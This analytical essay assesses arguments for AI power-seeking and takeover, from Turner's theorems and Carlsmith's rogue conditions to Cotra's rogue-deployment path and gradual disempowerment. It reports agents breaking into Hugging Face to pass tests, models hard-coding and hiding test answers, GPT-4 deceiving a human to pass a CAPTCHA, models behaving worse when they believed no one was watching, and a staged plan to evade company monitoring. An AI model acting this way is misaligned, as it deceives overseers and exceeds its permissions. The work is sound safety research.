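Thorstad's standard is too demanding in one respect, though. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas Carlsmith's premise is only that some deployed systems would seek power in harmful ways. If companies run millions of agents, even a rare tendency to seek power could matter a great deal. But a rare power-seeker would also have to get past many people and agents that don't share its aims.

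### How wrong would the goals have to be?

A system that slightly overvalued drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't take over the world. Thorstad describes two much worse kinds of misalignment. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent cares far too little about whether humans lose power. In "rapid swamping", the agent may care about humans losing power, but it values something else so much that an achievable amount of that thing would outweigh the harm.

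Swamping is much easier if the agent's goal has no upper limit. Let s be the weight of the agent's scruple against taking power, and G the value that taking power would add through its other goals. The agent refrains if s is greater than G. If finishing the migration is worth 1 and the agent has no other goals, G can't exceed 1, so an agent with a scruple of weight 2 always refrains. If the agent instead gets 1 for every record it ever processes, G could be in the billions, and the agent would take power even if its scruple had a weight of a million.

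A system could end up with the wrong goals because its developers reward the wrong thing. Stuart Russell imagines developers telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours to test millions of drugs. In a real but much simpler case, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Goals can also generalise badly. One agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. In new settings, it chopped as fast as it could and destroyed the forest.

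Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen, but sees no example nearly as misaligned as a takeover would require. Many of the examples involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also expects bad generalisation to become less likely as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

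The 2026 incidents are the best counterevidence to the GPT-4o example. Claude Mythos 5 could usually recognise output from a real system when shown it in isolation, but it rarely acted on this during its hacking exercise. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task. So a model can give the right answer in a conversation but underweight it when a task is going badly. This underweighting is real but not the catastrophic kind, since the evidence suggests that most of these agents were pursuing little beyond a passing score.

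Thorstad acknowledges that worse goals could be hard to detect, since an agent with such goals would have reason to hide them. That limits how much the record can reassure us, but it isn't evidence that such agents exist.

### A choice between one outcome and three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of possible next states. A reward function gives every state a value, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

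An agent might be able to either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and pick any of three others. If the values it assigns to the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best 75% of the time.

In this theory, a state's power is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each outcome's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state with three options has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

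The general proof works by rearranging the values assigned to outcomes, so it doesn't rely on independent draws. Suppose shutdown is worth 9 to an agent and the other outcomes are worth 5, 3 and 1, so the agent prefers shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the other 18. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

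But staying on is free in this example. Suppose that values are uniform between 0 and 1, and that resisting shutdown costs the agent c. Let Y be the value of shutdown and M the best of the other three values. The agent resists if M − c is greater than Y. The probability that M exceeds some number m is 1 − m³, and averaging over all values of Y gives:

P(resist) = (1 − c) − (1 − c⁴) / 4

With a penalty of 0.5, the probability falls to about 27%. The table also covers the case where staying on leads to 1,000 outcomes instead of three.

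| Cost of resisting | Three outcomes | 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 25% |

A scruple against interfering with shutdown acts as a penalty of this kind. Extra options can't fully overcome it, because even the best of 1,000 outcomes is worth no more than 1. If values ranged up to 1,000, a penalty of 0.5 would hardly matter, and the agent with three options would again resist about 75% of the time. So the result depends heavily on how strong the scruple is relative to what is at stake.

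Even when power is freely available, an optimal agent may not seek it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because going through the higher-power state is usually a detour.

### Are an agent's goals like a random draw?

These theorems are about optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues note that trained systems are rarely optimal and that many real tasks involve hidden information. They say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

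Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They considered decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience, and found that many are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing their objective can change which outcomes they bring about. If more outcomes require power than don't, most objectives will lead a retargetable system to seek power. An agent that carries out whatever instruction it gets seems highly retargetable. But people don't choose instructions at random, and most instructions are about things like databases.

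Thorstad's main objection is to the word "most". A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, three-quarters of the rearrangements favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one. Likewise, if training is reasonably good at producing agents that prefer shutdown to harming people, an agent with that preference isn't necessarily lucky to have it.

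He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The same theorem implies that if there are enough of these states, most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. In the example above, replacing shutdown with 97 kinds of sheep-counting would reduce the share of agents that stay on from 75% to 3%.

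If the theorem correctly predicts this behaviour, developers can easily make agents retire. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would see that all 97 states are much the same, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents do. This seems a serious problem for using the theorem to predict behaviour, though not for its mathematics.

We need to know which mistaken goals the migration agent's training is likely to produce. Because developers rewarded it for finishing, it is much more likely to acquire a goal such as making the checking program report success than a random preference among all possible worlds. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

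*The Veto Variable* (2026) starts from premises about an agent that persists over time, rather than from random goals, and concludes that people's ability to override the agent is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal is. The argument implies an incentive to resist but not how strong it is, and the paper concedes that it therefore can't predict whether the agent will resist. The strength matters because most of the agents in the table above do better by staying on when resisting has no downside, but few of them resist when the downside is large enough.

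Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown also doesn't show that it would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that agents might not need to do this to keep their options open. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

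### Which option gives more power?

Tarsney defends a more general version of the thesis. In his framework, an agent chooses between probability distributions over final outcomes, and it has more power if it can bring about a wider range of them. If one situation offers everything another does and something extra, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick the first. If the first situation extends the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to pick it.

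These results can sound true by definition, and Gallow makes a similar complaint about some definitions of power. Tarsney answers that they also imply that an agent will accept at least a small chance of something bad to reach a situation that extends its range in every direction. The results apply to survival too. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, while one that survives can usually get the same result as if it were gone by doing nothing, and has other options as well.

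Most real choices give an agent some abilities and take away others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has to choose between two kinds of influence.

- **A veto.** The agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
- **A boost.** The agent picks one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of 1/6.

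An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest should take the veto, which guarantees it a good result, whereas the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants one outcome and dislikes the rest equally should take the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success, compared with 1/3 under the veto. So we can't say which kind of influence agents will generally seek without knowing more about their goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem.

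The migration agent faces a similar choice on Thursday between having the administrator's password and a hostile security engineer, or no password and a helpful one. An agent that wants the records moved by Friday may well do better with the engineer's help, but one that wants to keep its access for months might prefer the password. We can't predict from the general thesis which option the migration agent will choose.

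The instrumental convergence thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be more useful to an expected-utility maximiser, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney expects most such agents to find it tempting unless pursuing it has serious downsides or they can already expect a very good result. The thesis supports far fewer predictions when many agents hold each other in check.

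An agent with a modest task can usually expect a good result. If the migration already has a 95% chance of finishing on time, absolute power could raise that by at most 5 percentage points, and a fairly weak scruple would outweigh that gain. If the chance is only 5%, the agent has far more to gain. This fits the 2026 incidents, in which agents broke into outside systems after their own tasks had become impossible or seemed hopeless.

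Tarsney considers scruples only briefly. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the two may roughly cancel out. But developers know something about the agents they train, and they try to make the aversion more likely. Tarsney doesn't argue that real agents will have anything like random goals, or that aligning them will be difficult. He points out, though, that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people a great deal.

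One agent's power also doesn't have to come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way. So an agent could gain a lot of power without disempowering the people it works for, as long as it reliably continues to defer to them.

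### Must a competent agent maximise one thing?

The theorems treat an agent as maximising a single score, which makes scruples look like just another quantity to trade off. Coherence arguments, such as Arbital's well-known *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, are supposed to justify this treatment. They generalise from cases like Omohundro's traveller, who wastes fuel driving in circles, to the claim that any highly competent agent will act as if it maximises a utility function.

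The usual theorem requires four conditions.

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two prospects, even if only to find them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C, provided the chance of C is small enough.

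An agent that violates one of the first three conditions can be vulnerable to a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Nobody has found such a series for violations of continuity. Suppose the migration agent won't accept any chance of entering a system without permission. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of this, or even a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be excessive, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. So an agent with an absolute scruple might be impossible to exploit in this way even if it doesn't fit the standard model.

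In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah makes the broader objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of actions it performs and 0 to every other sequence. Yet it has no plans and won't gather resources so that it can twitch for longer. We can therefore predict very little about what an agent will do from knowing that it maximises something. To predict power-seeking, we also have to assume that the agent cares about outcomes in the world.

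Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments still give us reason to expect agents to become more goal-directed. On a wiki page, the research group AI Impacts accepts Shah's point that any behaviour can be coherent, but suggests that more coherent agents will probably tend to be more goal-directed too.

Training is a more concrete reason to expect this. If developers reward an agent for moving records, copying them back and forth wastes time and lowers its score, so training will tend to eliminate that habit. Defenders of coherence arguments often mean something like this. The argument seems right, but it depends on developers rewarding outcomes, which is a fact about developers that the coherence theorems don't establish.

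By the same reasoning, a scruple against using stolen passwords is likely to last if training penalises the agent every time it uses one, because the agent then scores best by never doing so. But if the scoring program can't detect the theft, the scruple only slows the agent down, and training will tend to weaken it. Becoming more coherent could either extend an agent's scruples or remove them. If the agent that vetoed a deceptive email during the Hugging Face attack had been more consistent, it might have objected to both the email and the break-in, or to neither.

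### What a deadline changes

In the theory of Turner and colleagues, the discount rate γ measures how much an agent cares about the future. At γ = 0, it cares only about the next step. Suppose an agent that stays on must pass through a corridor to reach the three outcomes, and the corridor's value comes from the same distribution as the others. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the corridor with shutdown, so it stays on 50% of the time instead of 75%. The conjecture about accumulating resources concerns agents with γ close to 1, which care about the distant future almost as much as the present.

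A deadline has a similar effect because power takes time to acquire. Suppose the migration agent could spend three days breaking into the company's cloud account, and then work twice as fast. With five days left, it would get four days' worth of work done instead of five, so it is better off starting the migration right away. With 30 days left, it would get 54 days' worth done instead of 30. A Friday deadline therefore discourages slow ways of gaining power, but does little to discourage fast ones, such as reading a password in a settings file. A more capable agent will have more fast ways available.

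The deadline also has to be part of what the agent wants. An agent that wants the records to have reached the new database by Friday has no use for the password on Saturday, but one that wants the records to be in the new database has a reason to protect them indefinitely, including from the people who own them. An instruction in plain English may not distinguish between these goals, and an agent could do equally well in training with either.

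A short task also doesn't guarantee a short-term goal. If an agent wants a high score and believes that someone will review its work on Monday, it has a reason to keep trying to interfere with the review until then. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that could already produce the correct flags kept seeking access because they expected such a review.

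## How have the takeover arguments been rewritten for language-model agents?

Whether the migration agent will take the administrator's password depends on how much it minds stealing, what it expects to happen if it is caught, and how well the job is going without the password. We can't predict this from instrumental convergence alone. Since 2025, several writers have rewritten the takeover argument for agents like this. Some versions fill in such details, others replace the single-minded maximiser with something more like a person, and one has no power-seeking agent.

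### Three sets of conditions

In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith fills in details that he admits his 2021 report somewhat neglected. The report's six premises described how a whole catastrophe might unfold. In the essay, he instead asks what must be true of a single AI for it to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways nobody intended.

The first conditions concern agency. The AI has to be an agentic planner, as in the 2021 report, and planning has to drive what it does in the case at hand. It also has to be consistent enough to finish the plan it chose, and the evidence on goal drift matters most for this condition. Finally, the plans it considers have to include going rogue. An agent might never consider stealing, for example, because it would reject the idea at once or because it overlooked a theft it would have liked. Carlsmith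 worries more about relying on the second case, since people would be safe only as long as a very capable system kept making the same mistake.

The next conditions concern motivation. The AI has to care, at least in part, about an outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that cares about the unlimited future, but someone may well want an agent to help a company grow over five years. A model could also come to care about the long term by accident, for example if its aversion to harm extended to harm in the distant future.

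The last condition is that going rogue is the AI's best option overall, given everything it cares about. Carlsmith expects developers to build AI that meets the other conditions, or something close to them, because those conditions largely describe a good artificial employee. He is much less sure that AI will meet the last one, even if it is a superintelligent agent.

### When is going rogue worth it?

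Carlsmith compares the AI's best rogue plan with its best alternative. Ambition is how much the AI values the power it would gain, and inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it. Aversion to failure is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and satisfaction is how much it likes the alternative. Carlsmith doesn't combine these in a formula, but a simplified inequality, made up here for illustration, captures the main idea. The AI goes rogue if:

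pA − I − (1 − p)F > S

Here p is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, A is its ambition, I is its inhibition, F is its aversion to failure and S is its satisfaction. If A is 100, I is 20, F is 50 and S is 40, the condition becomes 150p > 110, so the AI prefers to go rogue only if p is above about 73%.

Carlsmith's own example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but if she did, she would have to live abroad under another name. With the numbers above, the theft is worth 5 to her (50 − 20 − 25) and her ordinary life is worth 40, so she doesn't steal.

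| Change to the starting numbers | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Satisfaction falls from 40 to 0 | 47% |
| Satisfaction rises from 40 to 70 | 93% |
| Aversion to failure rises from 50 to 200 | 87% |
| Ambition rises from 100 to 1,000 | 10% |
| Ambition falls from 100 to 60 | The AI never goes rogue |

The second row resembles the incidents of 2026, in which many agents had no permitted way to succeed and so had little to lose. An AI that could get rich by legally selling its services is closer to the third row.

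The inequality is crude. It counts the AI's inhibitions against the plan even if the plan fails, whereas Carlsmith attaches them to the path to success. If they counted only when the plan succeeded, the first threshold would be 69% instead of 73%. The inequality also assumes that the AI weighs everything on one scale, which leaves out absolute scruples.

Carlsmith thinks safety needn't rest entirely on perfect values or perfect containment, because developers can shape both an AI's options and its motivations. For example, they can make a theft harder or strengthen the AI's inhibitions. People prevent crime in both ways, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it's wrong.

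The incentive condition is also the weakest step in this version of the argument. Nobody knows how to measure the quantities it depends on in a real model, and they may change with the situation. People who accept every other condition can therefore still disagree about whether almost no agents will go rogue or many will.

### What overwhelming power simplifies

Much of the classic literature avoids this difficulty by assuming that the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger version, in which the AI can take over very easily and in many different ways.

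If success is almost certain, p is close to 1 and aversion to failure hardly matters. If there are many ways to succeed, the AI can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. An AI with a rule against lying, for example, might find a plan in which nothing it says meets its own definition of a lie. The inequality then reduces to A > S, so the AI only has to like the result of a takeover slightly better than the best alternative. Even a weak form of instrumental convergence makes that likely.

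Suppose an agent wants only to have made one paperclip and is 99.9% sure that it has. If taking over the world has no downside, the agent may as well do so and use the world's resources to keep checking. But if people would destroy the paperclip after a failed attempt, the agent should try only if it thinks the chance of failure is below 0.1%.

Carlsmith thinks the first superintelligent agent might have such an advantage if AI improved extremely fast, but doesn't find this obvious. Many slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and some could be guarding the new one. He worries more about a broader situation he calls global vulnerability, in which people keep their power only because they succeed in restricting their AIs' options, or because AIs with a real chance of taking power choose not to.

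Avoiding global vulnerability looks much harder, because the AIs that guard a superintelligence could join it or rebel separately. But an argument that relies on several AIs also requires them all to be misaligned at around the same time. If they have different goals and work together, each can expect a smaller share of the power, and it isn't obvious why they would make a deal with one another instead of with people.

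### Personalities instead of a single goal

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" of millions of copies of a model more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the question is whether it would make that choice.

Amodei rejects the view that AI will do what its developers train it to do, since models have already shown deception, blackmail and many other behaviours that nobody wanted. He also rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce models that seek power. He says this claim rests on the idea that power helps with nearly every task, so a model that learns from enough different tasks will learn to seek power in general. He objects that researchers have repeatedly failed to predict how models will generalise from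 their training, and that "clean-sounding stories" can easily be wrong.

Amodei also thinks the takeover story assumes the wrong kind of mind. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the text they learn to predict. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it installs a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to infer that power would help. This is close to Shanahan and janus's view that language models play characters, but Amodei expects training to make some characters last.

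The remaining argument is more moderate. Models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, and more may be as developers train models for longer tasks. Some will also be destructive. If a very capable model has a behaviour that is coherent, persistent and destructive, and people can't control the model well, the result could be catastrophic.

A model might try to take over without reasoning that power would serve its goal. It might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. It might also enjoy power for its own sake, as some people like the idea of being an evil mastermind.

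In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in production environments where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided it was a bad person. The researchers fixed this by instead telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. The experiment supports Amodei's claim that small features of training can have odd and wide-ranging effects. It also shows that developers can sometimes remove such an effect once they notice it.

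Amodei doubts that a balance of power between AIs would keep a single bad persona in check. Companies train their models in similar ways, perhaps from only a few base models, so the same fault could appear in many of them at once. He doesn't find testing before release very reassuring either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested in some of its tests, and when researchers altered a test model's internal activity to make it believe it wasn't being tested, it behaved worse.

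The weakest step in Amodei's argument is the claim that some of a model's odd tendencies will be both persistent and catastrophic. Suppose a model has 1,000 odd tendencies, of which 5% are persistent and 1% are catastrophic, and the two properties are independent. The chance that at least one tendency is both is about 39%. If 20% are persistent, the chance rises to about 86%. But if catastrophic tendencies usually don't persist, or developers usually find them first, the chance could be close to zero. These figures are invented, and Amodei gives none. His version is easier to accept than the classic argument mainly because he claims less.

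### Does it matter how many things an AI wants?

Amodei says that the pessimistic argument tacitly assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a reply also titled *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this a clear strawman. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that writers give a superintelligence a single goal only because that is easier to explain. Yudkowsky thinks one that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would have exactly the same results for humanity. Harlan Stewart, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, complains that Amodei doesn't say whose views he is describing, and that he demands proof of disaster when companies should have to prove that their projects are safe.

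There is a reasonable defence of Amodei's description. An agent with many goals may still end up behaving as if it had one. Suppose an agent can turn a million units of material into paperclips or staples. It values x units of paperclips at 1 − e⁻ˣ and y units of staples at 1 − 1/(1 + y), so neither can ever be worth more than 1. The best split makes the last unit of each equally valuable:

e⁻ˣ = 1 / (1 + y)²

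This gives x = 2 ln(1 + y), or about 28 units of paperclips and 999,972 of staples. The value of staples levels off more slowly, so nearly everything goes to staples. On this reading, Amodei is right about the behaviour that the classic argument predicts, but wrong to call it a hidden assumption, because people have argued for it as a conclusion.

Extra power can also be worth very little to the same agent. With 1,000 units of material, it would already get about 99.95% of the value it could get from a million. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should attempt one only if it were more than about 99.95% sure of success. So Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes little difference when gaining power requires no risk or sacrifice, but otherwise the shape of those goals matters a great deal.

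The deeper disagreement is whether such an AI would choose its actions by their outcomes at all. A coding agent might understand that taking over the world would make its program more likely to get written, and still just write the program. Its training may have taught it to write code without making it want to maximise the probability that the code exists. Experienced people often work this way too, doing what they have learned to do in familiar situations.

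Mowshowitz replies that an AI needn't judge everything by outcomes to seek power, because one that tried to be virtuous or follow rules would also conclude that it was good to become more powerful. He expects an AI's psychological complexity to fall away as it becomes more advanced and begins to act optimally. But an AI can find power useful and still refuse to seize it, as in Thorstad's example of the bank. A better reply is that reasoning from outcomes is effective, so somebody will eventually build a system that does it well, even if today's models mostly don't. That may be true, but it is a prediction about future developers and doesn't show that a model like Claude must become such a system.

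### From a badly written goal to one nobody wrote

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Amodei that developers don't choose a model's motivations directly, but they draw a much more pessimistic conclusion. In their 2025 book, they argue that training AI to succeed at hard tasks gives it motivations that nobody chose. *Resources for Chapter 4*, which accompanies the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", argues that training wouldn't remove the wrong motivations because a system can do well in training while wanting something else. Soares made the same argument in his 2023 post.

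The argument begins with the claim that developers grow AI systems rather than design them piece by piece. Training rewards whatever works, including cheating that nobody catches. More effective systems also tend to be more driven. So a very capable AI will pursue some goal with great determination, but probably not the one its developers intended. Almost any such goal gives it a reason to take resources and resist correction, and people lose the resulting conflict.

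*Aren't AIs just tools?*, another of the book's online resources, applies this to language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by directly returning the expected answers, and users reported that it hid this code in other files. Nobody at Anthropic had asked for that. In an earlier test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Yudkowsky and Soares take such cases as early signs that models are becoming less like tools.

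Their earlier writing located the problem in the pursuit of resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, published the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), which argued that there was no reason to expect artificial agents to have a human lust for power, because they wouldn't share our evolutionary history. It still expected them to seek resources, for the reasons Omohundro gave.

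Soares (2017) explained the danger in a talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares imagined Mickey programming the broom with a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The score omits penalties of −10 for flooding the workshop and −1,000,000 for killing someone. Because the broom maximises its expected score, it has a reason to keep fetching water even when there is a 99.9% chance that the cauldron is full.

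Soares called it confused to worry that AI would spontaneously develop humanlike desires, and said that "the AI system is its source code". In his example, Mickey programs a broom that does exactly what the program tells it to do, so in principle he could fix it by writing a better scoring function. Developers of a language model can change the rewards used in training, but they can't look up the resulting goal in the code or type in a replacement.

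The later argument doesn't outright contradict the earlier one, since the "wants" in the book needn't feel like human wants. Both versions also rely on instrumental convergence. But the main problem used to be writing down the right goal, and now it is getting any chosen goal into the system. The 2014 reason for expecting alien motives is also weaker now, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, even though it shares none of our evolution.

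The weakest step in the book's argument is from an AI having an unintended want to having one so strong and far-reaching that it would take over the world for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a shortcut when it returned the expected test answers, but that doesn't show it wanted anything after the tests. Some critics compare training with selective breeding rather than evolution, because evolution had no plan for humans, while breeders who wanted friendly dogs largely got them. Defenders of the book can reply that breeders start with an animal whose basic traits they already know, and critics can answer that developers can show a model billions of examples of what they want. Neither comparison settles how well training works, but the book's conclusion requires training to fail in a particularly dangerous way.

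### A takeover that starts inside an AI company

Cotra's August 2026 version of the takeover argument starts with agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Cotra, who works on loss-of-control risks at METR, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." In outline, her path to a takeover has four stages.

1. Agents establish a rogue deployment inside an AI company and keep it hidden.
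2. The group draws in newer models and weakens the company's ability to detect it.
3. The company hands over more of its work, until the group effectively controls the company and the models it develops.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, and the group becomes able to seize power by force.

In the classic argument, a superintelligent AI already has an overwhelming advantage when it turns on humanity. In Cotra's argument, the agents build their advantage over time, and people help by supplying computers and relying on the results. The group can also continue after individual agents have stopped. In August, Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be capable of the first stage within six months. This was not a forecast of a takeover within six months.

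It is hard to explain why the agents would keep going. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they made little effort to hide from people. A group would need a motive to stay hidden for months or years, and it would have to pass that motive on to new models that developers may have trained differently. Cotra answers that another jump as large as the one from earlier reward hacking to this incident might supply the motive. The incident makes this more plausible, but a single jump is a weak basis for predicting the next one.

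People also have a chance to stop the process at every stage. If each of the four stages had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole path would have a 41% chance of happening. If each had a 50% chance, the total would be 6%. The stages affect one another, though. A group that has disabled a company's monitoring in the second stage has a much better chance of completing the third.

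### Losing power without anyone seizing it

The remaining version of the argument doesn't require agents to hide anything or want power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control "without any coordinated power-seeking". Even if the migration agent finished by Friday, returned every password and stopped, it would still have done work that the company used to need a person for.

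The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought. Wages have made up around 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly every role, organisations that insist on using people will fall behind. People then lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.

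These losses can reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. The companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. The government could pay everyone an income, but that would make people even more dependent on it. Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first be richer than ever while losing influence relative to AI. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

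Aligning each AI system with its user's instructions therefore isn't enough, because every system might do what its user asked while the overall result moves further from what people want. Unlike the classic argument, this one applies well to weakly agentic AI, as long as it is competent and cheap. It fits the usual definition of takeover less well, since people would have agreed to many of the individual steps, but not to the outcome.

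Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this and a similar scenario for leaving out social conflict. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so society heads for disaster without meaningful opposition. But people interpret events, form movements and fight over new technology. Even the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it.

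It seems right to ask whether people would notice and resist, and Kulveit and colleagues do consider this. They answer that AI would also weaken people's means of resistance. Suppose people lose 10% of their remaining influence each year and win back 5% of what they have lost. Their influence settles at one third of its original level, where they lose and regain about 3.3 percentage points a year. But if their ability to win influence back shrinks in proportion to the influence they still have, they regain only about 1.1 points a year at that level, so their influence keeps falling towards zero.

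The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides would need to settle. To succeed, resistance has to start before people lose much of their economic power or stay strong afterward. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but not to expect it to succeed. A violent conflict over AI could also do great harm without restoring anyone's influence.

### What each version needs

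These arguments differ greatly in what they require of individual AI systems. In the table, a decisive advantage is something the AI must have before it attempts a takeover.

| Version | Persistent goals? | Long horizons? | Decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's classic argument | Yes | Yes | Usually assumed, which makes the incentives simple |
| Carlsmith | Yes, for at least one outcome in the world | Long enough to gain power and use it | No, but without one the incentives need checking case by case |
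| Amodei | Yes, though they may come from a personality | Yes, for most large-scale harm | No, but the AI must be extremely capable |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Yes | Yes | Yes, in effect, because the AI is superintelligent |
| Cotra | In the group, but perhaps not in each agent | Yes, for the group's project | No; the group gains one along the way |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | No |

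## Can capable AI be kept weakly agentic?

Most versions of the takeover argument depend on AI having persistent goals. If developers could build very capable AI without such goals, they might avoid the danger instead of just postponing it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested something close to this in a May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his complaint that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI.

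### The tool AI debate

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, adjust or ignore. An agent calculates which action would best advance some goal and then takes it, while a tool does the same calculation and shows the user the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always choose to build the tool, and that we should picture general AI this way by default. He also thought such a tool might help people solve the safety problem.

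Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* argues that showing the user a plan is harder than it sounds, because someone has to specify what makes an explanation good. If the program picks the explanation that leaves the user with the most accurate beliefs, it is already choosing its outputs for their effect on a person. If it picks the one that leads to the best result, a useful falsehood may score highest. Many good answers are also hard to check. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only with a search tree of billions of positions, and a doctor can't tell by looking at a DNA sequence whether it will produce a protein that cures cancer. Users would have to take such answers on trust, so their approval would be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

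Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally gives advice rather than acting on its own. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval. People overlook automatic actions like these while noticing the programs that ask for their input.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, adds two arguments about competition. One is that humans slow the work down. Suppose the database migration takes 10 hours of the AI's work and one hour of an engineer's approvals. Removing the engineer saves 9% of the time. If the AI becomes 20 times faster, its work takes half an hour, and removing the engineer saves two-thirds of the time. So the faster the AI gets, the larger the share of time a company saves by letting it act alone.

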